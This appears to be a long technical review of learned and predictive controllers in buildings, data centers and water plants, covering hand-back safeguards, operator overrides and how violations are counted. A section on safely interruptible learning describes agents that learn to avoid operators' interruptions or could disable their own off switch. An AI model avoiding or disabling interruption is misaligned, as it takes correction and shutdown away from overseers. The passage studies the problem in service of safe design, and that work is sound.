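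The simulation is still useful because it shows how much extra energy a limit requires. Pumps use less energy when the tank is fuller, since they don't have to lift the water as far. The existing rules hold the level near 6 meters. The RL program could choose its own level, but its reward included a large penalty for any level below 3 meters or above 7.2 meters. The lower limit was half a meter above the pumps' real minimum, while the upper limit was the alarm level itself, with no margin.

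| Control | Electricity (MWh) | Alarms at 7.2 m | Mean level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules (from records) | 379.8 | 1,671 | 6.05 |
| RL without inflow forecasts | 464.0 | 7.1 | 6.06 |
| RL with forecasts | 369.7 | 4.6 | 6.36 |
| RL with perfect forecasts | 342.3 | 4.0 | 6.58 |
| RL with forecasts, more weight on energy | 316.5 | 38.7 | not given |

The RL alarm figures are averages over many versions of the program from late in training. Four alarms were unavoidable because the tank was already too full when a period began.

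The headline saving comes from the last row, where the researchers changed the level-to-energy weighting from 2:1 to 1:2. This cut electricity use by 53 MWh and caused about 34 more alarms, or roughly 1.6 MWh saved per extra alarm. At 10 cents per kWh, the plant would save about 160 euros for each extra time it let partly treated wastewater through. The new weights also saved more electricity than perfect forecasts did with the old weights.

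The comparison with the existing rules is less reliable. The electricity use under those rules comes from the plant's records, while the RL program's comes from the model. A model error of a few percent could create or erase the 2.7% saving in the third row. Filipe and colleagues don't define an alarm precisely. If the 1,671 alarms are individual two-minute readings above 7.2 meters, they add up to about 56 hours, and a single long storm could account for many of them.

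*GVFs in the Real World* (2023) used RL methods to predict sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant in Canada, but the program sent no commands. According to the study, control would be difficult because a change in the chemical dose affects the pressure on a filter within 30 minutes, while too much of the chemical can reduce the filter's performance over months. A controller that plans a few hours ahead could meet every limit over those hours and still damage the filter.

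In *Real scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control*, a learned policy controlled the air supply at a full-scale wastewater plant. Some of the plant's bacteria use air to convert part of the ammonium into nitrite, and others turn the nitrite and the remaining ammonium into nitrogen gas. The policy had to keep the ratio of nitrite to ammonium at the right value, because too much or too little air leaves one of the two unused. The researchers calculated the policy on a mathematical model of the plant, using a method inspired by RL.

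They report that the model was more than 95% accurate. This figure measures how good the predictions were, not how often the real ratio left its range. The ratio is also only an intermediate target, and a plant can hold it steady while the total nitrogen in the discharged water is still too high. *Optimization of denitrification carbon source, nitrification aeration and coagulants dosing*, by Show, Guo and colleagues, describes another full-scale system, which uses machine learning to optimize the air supply and chemical doses at a municipal plant. The paper doesn't present the system as RL, so it adds to the evidence for learned models in water treatment but not for learned policies.

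## How people and fallback rules take back control

Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant could stop the RL program at any time and return to normal control. Many other field systems have a similar fallback that either software or a person can trigger.

| Event | What triggers it | What controls the equipment next |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-back after a violation | A measurement goes too far past its limit | The baseline controller |
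| Hand-back without a permitted command | Conflicting constraints or a software fault leave nothing to send | The baseline controller |
| Operator's override | A person who runs the plant switches the optimizer off or replaces its command | The baseline controller or the operator |
| Occupant's override | A person in the room changes the thermostat | The same controls as before, with a new setpoint |

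A return to manual or fallback control directly shows that the plant went outside a limit only when it follows a violation. An optimizer can run out of permitted commands while every measurement is within its limits, and people step in before violations, after them, and when none occur.

### BCOOLER's off switch

In the two cooling plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the existing rules were in control by default. BCOOLER sent recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. None of BCOOLER's twelve settings could affect this switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for AI agents in general, with override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and cannot be tampered with by the agent.

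BCOOLER switched off automatically if a violation exceeded a tolerated amount, or if a bug or conflicting constraints left it with no command to send. The development team and Trane could also each switch it off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

The paper doesn't explain how BCOOLER regained control after an automatic hand-back. If a program resumes as soon as the measurement returns within its limit, the conditions that caused the violation may still be present. An energy minimizer will then push the measurement back to the limit, and the plant may keep switching between the two controllers. The controller in the Lausanne lecture hall avoided this by waiting until its violation account had recovered. A manual restart also avoids it and prompts someone to look for the cause, but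 the plant loses the savings until that person arrives.

A hand-back can shorten a violation but can't undo it at once. Suppose a thermostat takes over the Brussels house when the house is 2 K too cold and the outdoor temperature is 0 °C. Even at full output, the heat pump needs about 3.4 hours to bring the house back to 21.5 °C. The *Singapore Consensus* says of agents in general that whoever controls the environment must reverse an agent's effects when necessary, as well as stop the agent. In a building, the baseline controller has to reverse those effects, so recovery depends on its old rules and the equipment's spare capacity.

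Hand-backs also helped the team find faults. BCOOLER filled short gaps in a sensor's data with recent readings, and automatic checks caught many other errors. But the team noticed some data problems only through close monitoring or because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

Luo and colleagues don't report how many hand-backs or manual stops occurred, how long they lasted, or how large a violation the plants tolerated. They also don't explain why one of the experiments paused in August.

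### Google's safeguards in 2018

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that BCOOLER was modeled on. Since 2016, a program had recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centers, who applied them by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked for an automatic version. The new program read thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent its own commands.

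The system had eight safeguards:

- **Uncertainty estimates.** The program discarded commands in which it had low confidence.
- **Two checks on each command.** The program checked its commands against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checked them again against its own.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Software watched for constraint violations.
- **Constant communication.** The program in the cloud stayed in contact with the equipment on site.
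- **Automatic failover.** After a violation, the system went to a neutral state.
- **Smooth transfer.** The change of control avoided sudden jumps in the settings.
- **Backup rules.** The usual on-site rules could take over whenever the program was off.
- **Human override.** Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took precedence.

The local check still works if the cloud software is faulty, but like any limit on commands, it can't guarantee that a server aisle won't overheat, and monitoring detects overheating only after it happens. Smooth transfer delays the correction, as the smoothed commands did in the Chinese server rooms.

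Google also restricted the program to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy use per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. They don't say how often the system failed over, operators left AI control, or a measurement exceeded a limit, so their account is good evidence of how Google designed the safeguards but not of how well they worked.

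Sources disagree about whether this system used RL. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe neural networks that predict the results of possible commands, which would also fit predictive control with a learned model, so Rawat doesn't count the system as confirmed RL. In the trade press, however, ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* compares it to the RL in DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) also describes Google's cooling system as RL.

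The best public evidence for RL comes from Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google. They write that BCOOLER's core RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. Their statement comes close to the primary source Rawat asks for, but it doesn't describe the earlier algorithm in enough detail to settle the question.

### How often plant operators switch MPC off

Refineries and chemical works usually measure how much operators use MPC by its uptime, the share of time that the controller is on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers had an average uptime of 86%, and a Solomon study of ethylene plants that found 77%, equivalent to 84 days a year with the controller off.

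The article gives no sample sizes, and its figures are old, since it calls a survey by Qin and Badgwell recent. The figures also aren't override rates, because a controller can be off for maintenance or other technical reasons. For example, Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* mentions faulty instruments as a reason to turn off all or part of a controller.

The first article also estimates that 25% of MPC applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years. It gives no source for these figures, and the second part of the series presents a software product for maintaining such controllers.

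Uptime also doesn't measure partial overrides. In *Switching off*, Boder draws on 39 years in the industry to describe a more common problem, in which operators narrow the controller's limits until it has almost no freedom left. The controller can then have an uptime of 100% while the operators in effect choose the settings. At one oil refinery, operators had gradually tightened most of the limits on a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Nearly all of the basic controllers were stuck at a limit, so the optimizer had nothing left to optimize, and it had been off for some time.

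Boder gives several reasons why operators switch a controller off completely. The controller may lack an important constraint, or the plant may have changed so that the model no longer fits. An operator may have missed the training or prefer to run the unit by hand. Large controllers are especially likely to be switched off, because operators tend to turn off the whole program when only one part has a problem.

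A controller's correct action sometimes looks wrong to operators. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a paper machine, where steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. After a disturbance, the second steam pressure reaches its limit. With separate control loops, the first moisture would return to its target and the second would stay off target. The MPC instead lets the first moisture drop below its target so that the second can get closer to its own. To an operator used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction.

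Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may turn MPC off whenever they don't understand what it is doing, and sometimes leave it off for the rest of the shift. They also describe the opposite problem of operators leaving all responsibility to the MPC. They recommend showing operators where the controller predicts the process will go and which limits are constraining it.

According to Boder, most plants let operators adjust the controller's limits, while a few lock some of them and allow little more than switching the controller on or off. Locked limits prevent operators from partly overriding the controller unnoticed, and engineers then have to deal with the problem properly each time the controller is switched off. But an operator who objects to one locked limit may have to switch off the whole controller.

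### Building operators

Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, report on a 2023 workshop of researchers, companies and government agencies. They warn that a few complaints from occupants or one frustrated building operator can end a project, however large its savings. They are judging from experience and give no override rates.

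In their account of the MPC trials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Henze and colleagues describe two ways of keeping control on site. A watchdog program screened the MPC's setpoints before the rooftop cooling units received them. Later, the laboratory's engineers programmed simple rules that imitated the MPC by adjusting the supply-air temperature according to the outdoor temperature. They report that these rules achieved much of the MPC's energy savings with far less complexity. Operators can read such rules and predict what they will do, which is much harder with an optimizer.

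Operators can also override an optimizer at the equipment without switching it off, as they did in the same building when they closed the dampers to keep out wildfire smoke. Someone then has to update the optimizer, or its plans will be wrong.

### Occupants and smart thermostats

The best counts of occupants' overrides come from demand response, in which a utility changes customers' thermostat settings for a few hours to reduce the load on the grid. Customers can usually change the settings back.

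*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021) used data from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. Utilities lost a similar share of the expected power reduction to overrides. The strongest predictors of overrides were how often people normally changed their setpoint, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and earlier experience with demand response.

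*Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) found a much higher rate. In data donated by ecobee thermostat owners, users overrode 35% of the utility's interventions. The two studies covered different customers and events and may have counted overrides differently, so neither rate describes how people behave in general.

Even when few households override each event, many may override at least once over a summer. If every household had a 12.9% chance of overriding each event, independent of the other events, 75% would override at least one of ten events. The real share is probably lower, because the same people tend to override repeatedly. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 US households, found that earlier overrides helped to predict later ones. Override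 rates also varied by type of home and were generally highest in semi-detached houses.

In ASHRAE's *How users overriding smart thermostats affects energy performance*, a researcher describes looking for conditions under which people repeatedly overrode their thermostats in everyday use. Most thermostats had few overrides, and the conditions varied too much to predict overrides.

These rates don't apply directly to RL trials. A household in demand response reacts to a change that lasts a few hours, while an RL program may control the heating for weeks. People in a trial may also hesitate to interfere with the experiment, or have a researcher they can call.

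The papers on the RL field trials described so far don't include override counts that would allow a comparison. The paper on the Madrid house, for example, doesn't report how often the residents changed their thermostats.

### What an override can mean

An override can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different response:

- **A real hazard.** An operator sees the water flow through a chiller dropping and takes over before the machine trips. Engineers then have to find out whether the controller or the equipment was at fault.
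- **A missing constraint.** The constraints of the Berkeley MPC didn't cover wildfire smoke until the researchers added a mode for it.
- **Distrust.** The paper-machine operator sees a correct move that looks like an error. A better display may be enough.
- **Inconvenience.** As with the slow floor heating in Madrid, the controller may be working as intended but not suit the people in the house.

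A log entry such as "AI control off, 14:05" looks the same in all four cases, so a count of overrides is hard to interpret unless someone records the reasons.

An override also hides what the controller would have done next. Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 45 °F, and an operator switches to the old rules when it reaches 44.6 °F and is still rising. If the water then peaks at 44.8 °F, that reading doesn't show whether the controller was about to exceed the limit or about to cool the water anyway.

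Operator takeovers can make a controller look safer than it is over a whole trial. Suppose an optimizer left alone for 1,000 hours would violate a limit in 20 of them, or 2%. If operators take over in 15 of those 20 hours and prevent the violations, the optimizer's record will have 5 violations in 985 hours, or about 0.5%. The controller can also look less safe than it is if someone counts unnecessary takeovers as prevented violations.

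After an override, the optimizer can keep calculating commands without sending them. The first shows what it would have done had it stayed in control. Later commands may differ from what it would have sent, because they respond to a plant that an operator or fallback rule is now controlling. Estimating what the optimizer would have done after the first command requires a model of the plant, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model.

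### Safely interruptible learning

Interrupting a program that keeps learning creates a further problem, because the program also learns from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one step, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

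Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the program's own behavior. In state $s$, the program chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t\,I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, such as a building's old rules. $I(s)$, which is between 0 and 1, indicates whether to interrupt in state $s$, and $\theta_t$ is a cap that rises toward 1 over time. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it approaches the behavior that would be best if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

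Whether this works depends on how the program learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard RL methods that estimate the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each action. After an action with reward $r$ leads to state $s'$, they move their estimates toward different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of who is in control, whereas Sarsa uses the action taken next, $a_{\text{next}}$, even if a person imposed it.

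For example, suppose the reward is minus the energy used and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A warm-water setpoint uses 10 kWh now and leads to a state where the best next command has a value of −50, but an operator always steps in there and sends a command with a value of −60. A cold-water setpoint uses 14 kWh now and leads to a different state, where the best next command also has a value of −50 and nobody steps in.

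| Method | Value of warm setpoint | Value of cold setpoint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55 | −14 + 0.9 × (−50) = −59 | Warm |
| Sarsa | −10 + 0.9 × (−60) = −64 | −14 + 0.9 × (−50) = −59 | Cold |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions and that Sarsa is not. Interruptions lead Sarsa to learn to avoid the operator, but they do not have this effect on Q-learning. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

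A program that can reach its own off switch could disable it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which a simulated agent can earn more reward by pressing a button that prevents it from being interrupted. BCOOLER had no such command, so it could have avoided interruptions only through the plant settings it chose.

### Assumptions that a real plant doesn't meet

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a program that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A building has continuous temperatures and changing weather, and its constraints are there partly to stop the program from ever trying some actions. The proof also covers only one learner, though *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several.

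The cap $\theta_t$ is the probability that the program obeys after someone has pressed the button. The proof requires it to stay below 1 so that the program can still explore states in which people always interrupt. One permitted schedule is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ and five-minute steps, the program would still ignore a pressed button in about 9% of steps after a year. A smaller $c$ reduces this share, but a plant needs a switch that always works. With such a switch, the program may never learn what happens without an interruption in states where people always step in.

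Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct, which may be the hardest assumption to meet in a building. If an operator steps in because a constraint is missing, the override contains information that the controller needs. Q-learning ignores that information and will choose the same warm setpoint again. Sarsa might avoid the setpoint, but it might also avoid it if the operator had stepped in out of habit. Neither method can distinguish an override made for safety from one made out of preference, so a person has to find the reason and, if necessary, add the constraint.

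### Retraining from interrupted logs

The theorem doesn't cover BCOOLER, but the problem it addresses arises there. Luo and colleagues retrained BCOOLER every day on the data collected so far. Its networks learned to predict 15-minute peaks, which, like Sarsa's target, depend on what happened next, including any change of controller.

Suppose BCOOLER sends a command at 10:00 that would push the water to 45.8 °F by 10:15, above its limit of 45 °F. At 10:05 the water is at 44.9 °F, and an operator switches to the old rules, which cool it again. The log now pairs BCOOLER's command with a peak of 44.9 °F. A network trained on this record underestimates how warm the water gets after that command, so the filter is more likely to permit it next time, which makes a later violation more likely.

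The effect would be small if interruptions were rare, because each one affects only the last few commands before it. But those commands are often the ones closest to a limit, where the plant has the least data. The paper doesn't explain how the team treated 15-minute periods that included a hand-back.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted records is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a command warms the water on ten occasions and operators step in on the eight when it warms fastest. If the team deletes those eight records, the network learns only from the two mildest cases.

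Training on shorter steps, each labeled with the command the equipment actually carried out, is safer. The record from 10:00 to 10:05 then shows the effect of BCOOLER's command, and the next record shows the effect of the old rules' command. Both records are valid, whichever controller chose the command. This requires an accurate log of executed commands, which isn't guaranteed, as the lost messages in the Indiana house show.

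Even accurate records can't show what happens in conditions that people never allow. Rawat demonstrates the general problem in a simulated pricing task, in which a program had to rank six policies using only old records. One set of records came from randomly chosen prices, so it covered every action well. But the best policy spent 75% of its time in market conditions that these records hardly covered, and the estimated ranking was unrelated to the true one (correlation −0.04). With records from seven different past policies, which covered those conditions, the correlation rose to 0.70. Likewise, if operators always step in at 44.6 °F, a plant's records contain little about how the optimizer behaves between 44.6 and 45 °F.

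Scheduled changes of control create a different incentive. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, because a program should then prepare for the interruption instead of ignoring it. In trials that alternate controllers, this preparation could distort the results. If a heating controller's plan accounts for its turn ending at midnight, it can use less energy by letting the Brussels house cool by an extra degree before then, leaving the baseline controller to supply about 10 kWh of heating. BCOOLER planned only 15 minutes ahead, so it had little opportunity to do this, but an MPC with a 24-hour horizon would have plenty.

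## How violations are counted and what published trials leave out

A trial can produce thousands of temperature readings for each room, which a paper usually reduces to one or two summary statistics. The choice of statistic can change which controller looks better, even when the readings are accurate and complete.

### Two invented days and four measures

Suppose two controllers, A and B, heat the same office on two similar winter days. The room should be at 21.0 °C or above from 8:00 to 18:00. The temperatures below are invented, and each one holds steady for an hour.

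| Hour beginning | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (°C) | 20.0 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| B (°C) | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Controller A starts heating too late and then lets the temperature dip twice. Controller B keeps the room slightly too cold through the middle of the day.

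| Measure | A | B | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 3 | 1 | B |
| Share of time outside the limit | 30% | 50% | A |
| Largest violation | 1.0 K | 0.5 K | B |
| Size times duration | 1.6 K h | 1.9 K h | A |

The number of violations is the least stable of these measures. If B's room warmed to 21.0 °C for one minute at noon, B's count would double, while the other three figures would barely change. A tolerance can matter even more. If the researchers ignore violations of up to half a degree, B has none and A still has one.

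Researchers have used several of these measures for decades. *Long term evaluation of the general thermal comfort conditions* (2002) describes one method that counts the hours outside a range and another that weights those hours by temperature. *Statistical analysis of ranking capability of long term thermal discomfort indices* cites some studies that count how often a building exceeds 25 or 26 °C and others that use the "percentage outside range" from an ISO standard.

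Simulators also measure violations differently. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which simulates groups of buildings, calculates the share of time steps that are too cold or too hot, with a separate figure for each. BOPTEST, the collection that includes the Brussels house, calculates discomfort in kelvin-hours (K h) per zone. Converting a result from one measure to the other requires the underlying temperatures.

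A good temperature score can also hide a problem with another measure, such as air quality. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller built for a competition that didn't score indoor air quality. Because BOPTEST does score it, the researchers added a minimum airflow and a damper control based on carbon dioxide before testing the controller there. They reported temperature, energy and carbon dioxide separately rather than combining them into one ranking.

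### Averages and empty hours

Averaging temperatures over time can hide violations. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) measures comfort from hourly average temperatures because most buildings already have thermostats that can supply them. If a room is 1 K below its minimum temperature for 15 minutes and 0.5 K above it for the other 45, the hourly average is 0.125 K above the minimum. The hour therefore counts as compliant despite 0.25 K h of violation.

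*Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) also averages its comfort measure over all the zones in a building. As with the averaged reward in the Madrid house, this can hide one very cold room when the others are comfortable.

The share of time in violation depends on which hours are counted. In the Berkeley offices where Zanetti and colleagues tested MPC, the scheduled occupied hours are 5:00 to 22:00 on weekdays, or 85 hours a week. Five hours outside the limits would be 5.9% of those hours but 3.0% of the whole week. The schedule can also differ from when people are there. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) permits 21 to 24 °C in a simulated house when it is occupied and 15 to 30 °C when it is empty, so 18 °C counts as a violation only when the house is scheduled as occupied.

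### Why the baseline's violations matter

An optimizer's violation rate alone doesn't show whether it did better or worse than the old rules. Suppose the optimizer is outside its limits for 3% of occupied hours. The occupants are worse off if the old rules were outside those limits for 0.5% of the time in similar weather, but the optimizer has halved the problem if the old rules were outside them for 6%.

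At the 2023 workshop described by Henze and colleagues, Filip Jorissen of the building-control company BuilTwins said that savings depend mainly on "how bad the original control was". Improvements in comfort also depend mainly on this. Several participants recommended repairing old faults, such as stuck dampers, before installing an optimizer. If a team repairs a damper and installs an optimizer in the same week, the optimizer may get credit for preventing violations that the repair prevented.

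The Berkeley trial shows how much a baseline can change. In 2020, the fans ran at nearly constant speed all year. After the first MPC tests, the building's engineers added occupancy schedules and rules that adjusted the air pressure, so the MPC's later savings were measured against a different baseline. In spring 2025, after three compressors had failed, zones overheated for parts of the day under both the MPC and the baseline. Reporting only the MPC's violation rate would make overheating caused by the broken compressors look like a control problem.

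The two controllers also need to be compared in similar weather. Researchers often adjust energy use for outdoor temperature, and they need to adjust violation counts too, because violations cluster on the days with the most demanding weather. Suppose both controllers violate a limit on half of all days below −5 °C and never on other days. If the optimizer runs on eight such days and the baseline on two, the optimizer will have violations on four days and the baseline on one, although they perform equally well.

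### Excluded days and changed limits

Researchers often leave out days when a sensor, network or machine failed. This is reasonable for estimating savings under normal operation, but it can remove most of the violations. Suppose a 30-day trial has 6 K h of violations over 27 normal days and 30 K h over the three days when the connection to the thermostat failed. The average is 1.2 K h a day over the whole trial, but only 0.2 K h a day if the fault days are left out.

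Using a remote optimizer adds the risk of a lost connection, whereas a compressor can fail under any controller. Both figures are therefore useful, along with the cause of each fault. The 20-hour daily minimum in the Indiana comparison can exclude days with long interruptions.

Limits that change during a trial create a similar problem, as when Luo and colleagues relaxed some of BCOOLER's limits. Suppose a team in a hypothetical trial raises the upper limit on water temperature from 45 to 46 °F halfway through, and the water spends 10 hours at 45.5 °F in each half. Under the limits in force at the time, only the 10 hours in the first half count as violations.

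| Limit used for counting | Hours in violation |
|---|---|
| Original limit throughout | 20 |
| Limit in force at the time | 10 |
| Final limit throughout | 0 |

All three counts are accurate. If the old limit was a mistake, the last count is the most relevant, but readers need the first count to see how much the change improved the result.

Schedules can also change the limits. When the Berkeley engineers introduced occupancy schedules, the MPC began taking its temperature bounds from them. The average cooling setpoint is 23 °C during occupied hours and 26 °C otherwise. A room at 25 °C at midnight is therefore within its limits, but it would be 2 °C too warm under the daytime setpoint.

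### What "no violations" supports

A trial with no violations still leaves some uncertainty about how often they happen. Let $p$ be the chance of a violation in any one hour, and suppose the hours are independent. The chance of $n$ hours without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

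The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when $n$ is above about 30.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (Zhan et al.) reports more than 2,000 hours without a thermal violation. If those hours were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be about 3/2,000, or 0.15% per hour. But errors in buildings cluster in time, so neighboring hours are not independent. If whole days are the independent units, 2,000 hours are only 83 observations.

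| Independent unit | Observations | Upper bound | Equivalent in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 2,000 | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| Day | 83 | 3.6% | 13 days with a violation |
| Week | 12 | 22% | 12 weeks with a violation |

The bound for weeks uses the exact formula because 12 observations are too few for the approximation. Each bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

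The same uncertainty affects trials that do find violations. If an optimizer violates a limit on 5 of 83 days, the 95% confidence interval for its daily violation rate runs from roughly 2% to 14%. A baseline that violated the limit on 9 of 83 comparable days would have almost twice the observed rate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they found none, and how many patients they followed for how long. In a building, thoroughness depends on the sensors. A log with one reading every 15 minutes can miss a ten-minute hot spot, and a sensor at the end of an aisle can miss one in the middle. If the records catch only half of the days with violations, the upper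 bound doubles from 3.6% to 7.2% of days.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trial. Suppose a cooling controller violates its limit on every day above 35 °C and the site has 40 such days a year. That is 11% of days, three times the bound, yet an 83-day trial in spring could record no violations.

Rare faults are hard to capture for the same reason. If a chiller fails at random about once every two years, an 83-day trial has an 89% chance of including no failure. Extending the trial over more mild days with working equipment would tighten the bound but add no evidence about hot days or failures. To learn about those, researchers have to wait for them, simulate them, or create them deliberately with backup equipment ready.

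Few trials last a full year. The summary tables by Khabbazi and colleagues include only two year-long tests, one of RL in a mixed-use building in Nashville and one of MPC in a gas station's shop in California. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey in which only seven studies, or 14%, reported more than 12 months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than 24.

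### How trial design affects savings

Khabbazi and colleagues examined how the design of a field trial affects its published savings. They contacted 32 researchers for basic information missing from 45 of the 104 papers and received 26 replies. They then removed tests whose savings they considered unreliable.

| Reason for removal | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| None (all tests) | – | 206 |
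| Simulated baseline | 54 | 152 |
| Small part of a building, or a small test chamber | 70 | 82 |
| Less than seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Incomplete description | 16 | 53 |

The remaining 53 tests came from 30 papers, or 29% of the total. The other 71% used protocols that may give misleading estimates of savings. Only 9% of papers gave a confidence interval for the savings.

Each of the three design choices went with higher savings. The averages below give longer tests more weight.

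- **Simulated baselines.** Savings were higher when researchers compared a real optimizer with a simulated baseline instead of a measured one. There were too few such tests for a statistical comparison.
- **Partial control.** In commercial buildings, average energy savings were 27% when the optimizer controlled part of the building and 13% when it controlled all of it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.004).
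- **Short tests.** In homes, average cost savings were 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

These comparisons are between different trials, so other differences between the buildings may have contributed. The explanations Khabbazi and colleagues suggest are plausible, though, and they also matter for measuring violations. A simulated baseline can be wrong by as much as the saving itself, and it provides no measured violations for comparison. When an optimizer lets one room cool, heat flows in from the rooms next door. This makes the optimizer's energy use look lower, and if the neighboring rooms become too cold, a trial that measures only the controlled room won't record it.

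A short winter test can start with walls that the baseline controller has already warmed. As the walls release their heat, the optimizer can use less energy for a few days and still keep the room within its temperature limits. Any resulting violations may appear only after the test, when the baseline is back in control.

After removing the less reliable tests, Khabbazi and colleagues found average energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. They could not have calculated a meaningful average for violations from the published figures, because the trials used different limits and measures.

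### How rarely comfort appears in the results

The review's summary tables list each paper's objectives and main results. Only six of the 104 entries give a result for comfort, temperature tracking or an electrical limit, and only one mentions temperature violations. In that 49-day test in an office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, RL reduced violations by 68% compared with a simulated baseline, at similar energy use. The table doesn't show whether the 68% refers to the number, duration or size of the violations.

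The papers may contain more than the tables show. For example, the entry for BCOOLER lists only its energy savings, although Luo and colleagues also published a chart of how often the plant met its constraints. Readers who rely on the tables to compare trials will learn much more about savings than about constraints.

Khabbazi and colleagues also published an open dataset with more details of each trial. They say it includes objectives, test durations and reported benefits, but they don't mention a column for violations. Their recommendations for future trials cover costs, electricity prices, building properties and climate, but not the reporting of violations.

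When papers do mention comfort, they use different terms. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that comfort tolerances are "not stated in a common form" and give three examples:

- an MPC that reduced energy use by about 12% with an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C
- an RL controller that cut energy costs by up to 45% and stayed within 1.2 °C of its setpoints
- a simulation-based design that kept PPD below 10%, with minimum values of 6.2% in winter and 3.4% in summer

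The first figure could be a change in the average temperature or the largest change at any moment. The second is a distance from the setpoint, so whether a room 1.2 °C away is in violation depends on the permitted band. The 3.4% can't be a PPD under the standard formula, whose minimum is 5%, so it must be either a different quantity or an error.

The same review also describes a system that saved 17.8% of the energy while keeping the predicted mean vote within the comfort range for 92% of occupied hours. The room was outside the range for the other 8%, or four hours in a 50-hour working week. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues recommend that developers of learned controllers state the permitted range in advance and report violations in the same terms as any guarantee they make.

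### Unpublished trials and missing results

Trials with poor results may be less likely to reach a journal. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish could unconsciously influence how researchers tune a simulated baseline. Their review covers only published papers, so it can't show how many trials ended early or were never published.

The published record includes some poor results. In a study of nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, outcomes ranged from a 91% energy saving to a 30% increase in energy use.

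Some published trials leave out results. The summary tables list nine papers without measured savings from the experiment, and five of these give simulated savings instead. There may be good reasons, such as a test too short for a fair comparison, but a reader who sees only the simulated figure could mistake it for a field result. Violations could also go unreported, especially if a few complaints end a trial before there is enough data for a paper.

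Henze and colleagues recommend that neutral third parties measure the results of field trials, instead of researchers with an interest in attractive findings. They also call for open standards for measuring savings. The same standards could require a count of violations.

### The minimum record

To let readers judge how well a controller kept within its limits, a trial would need to publish at least the following:

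- **The limits.** For each one, the value, the hours when it applies, the sensor that measures it, and any tolerance.
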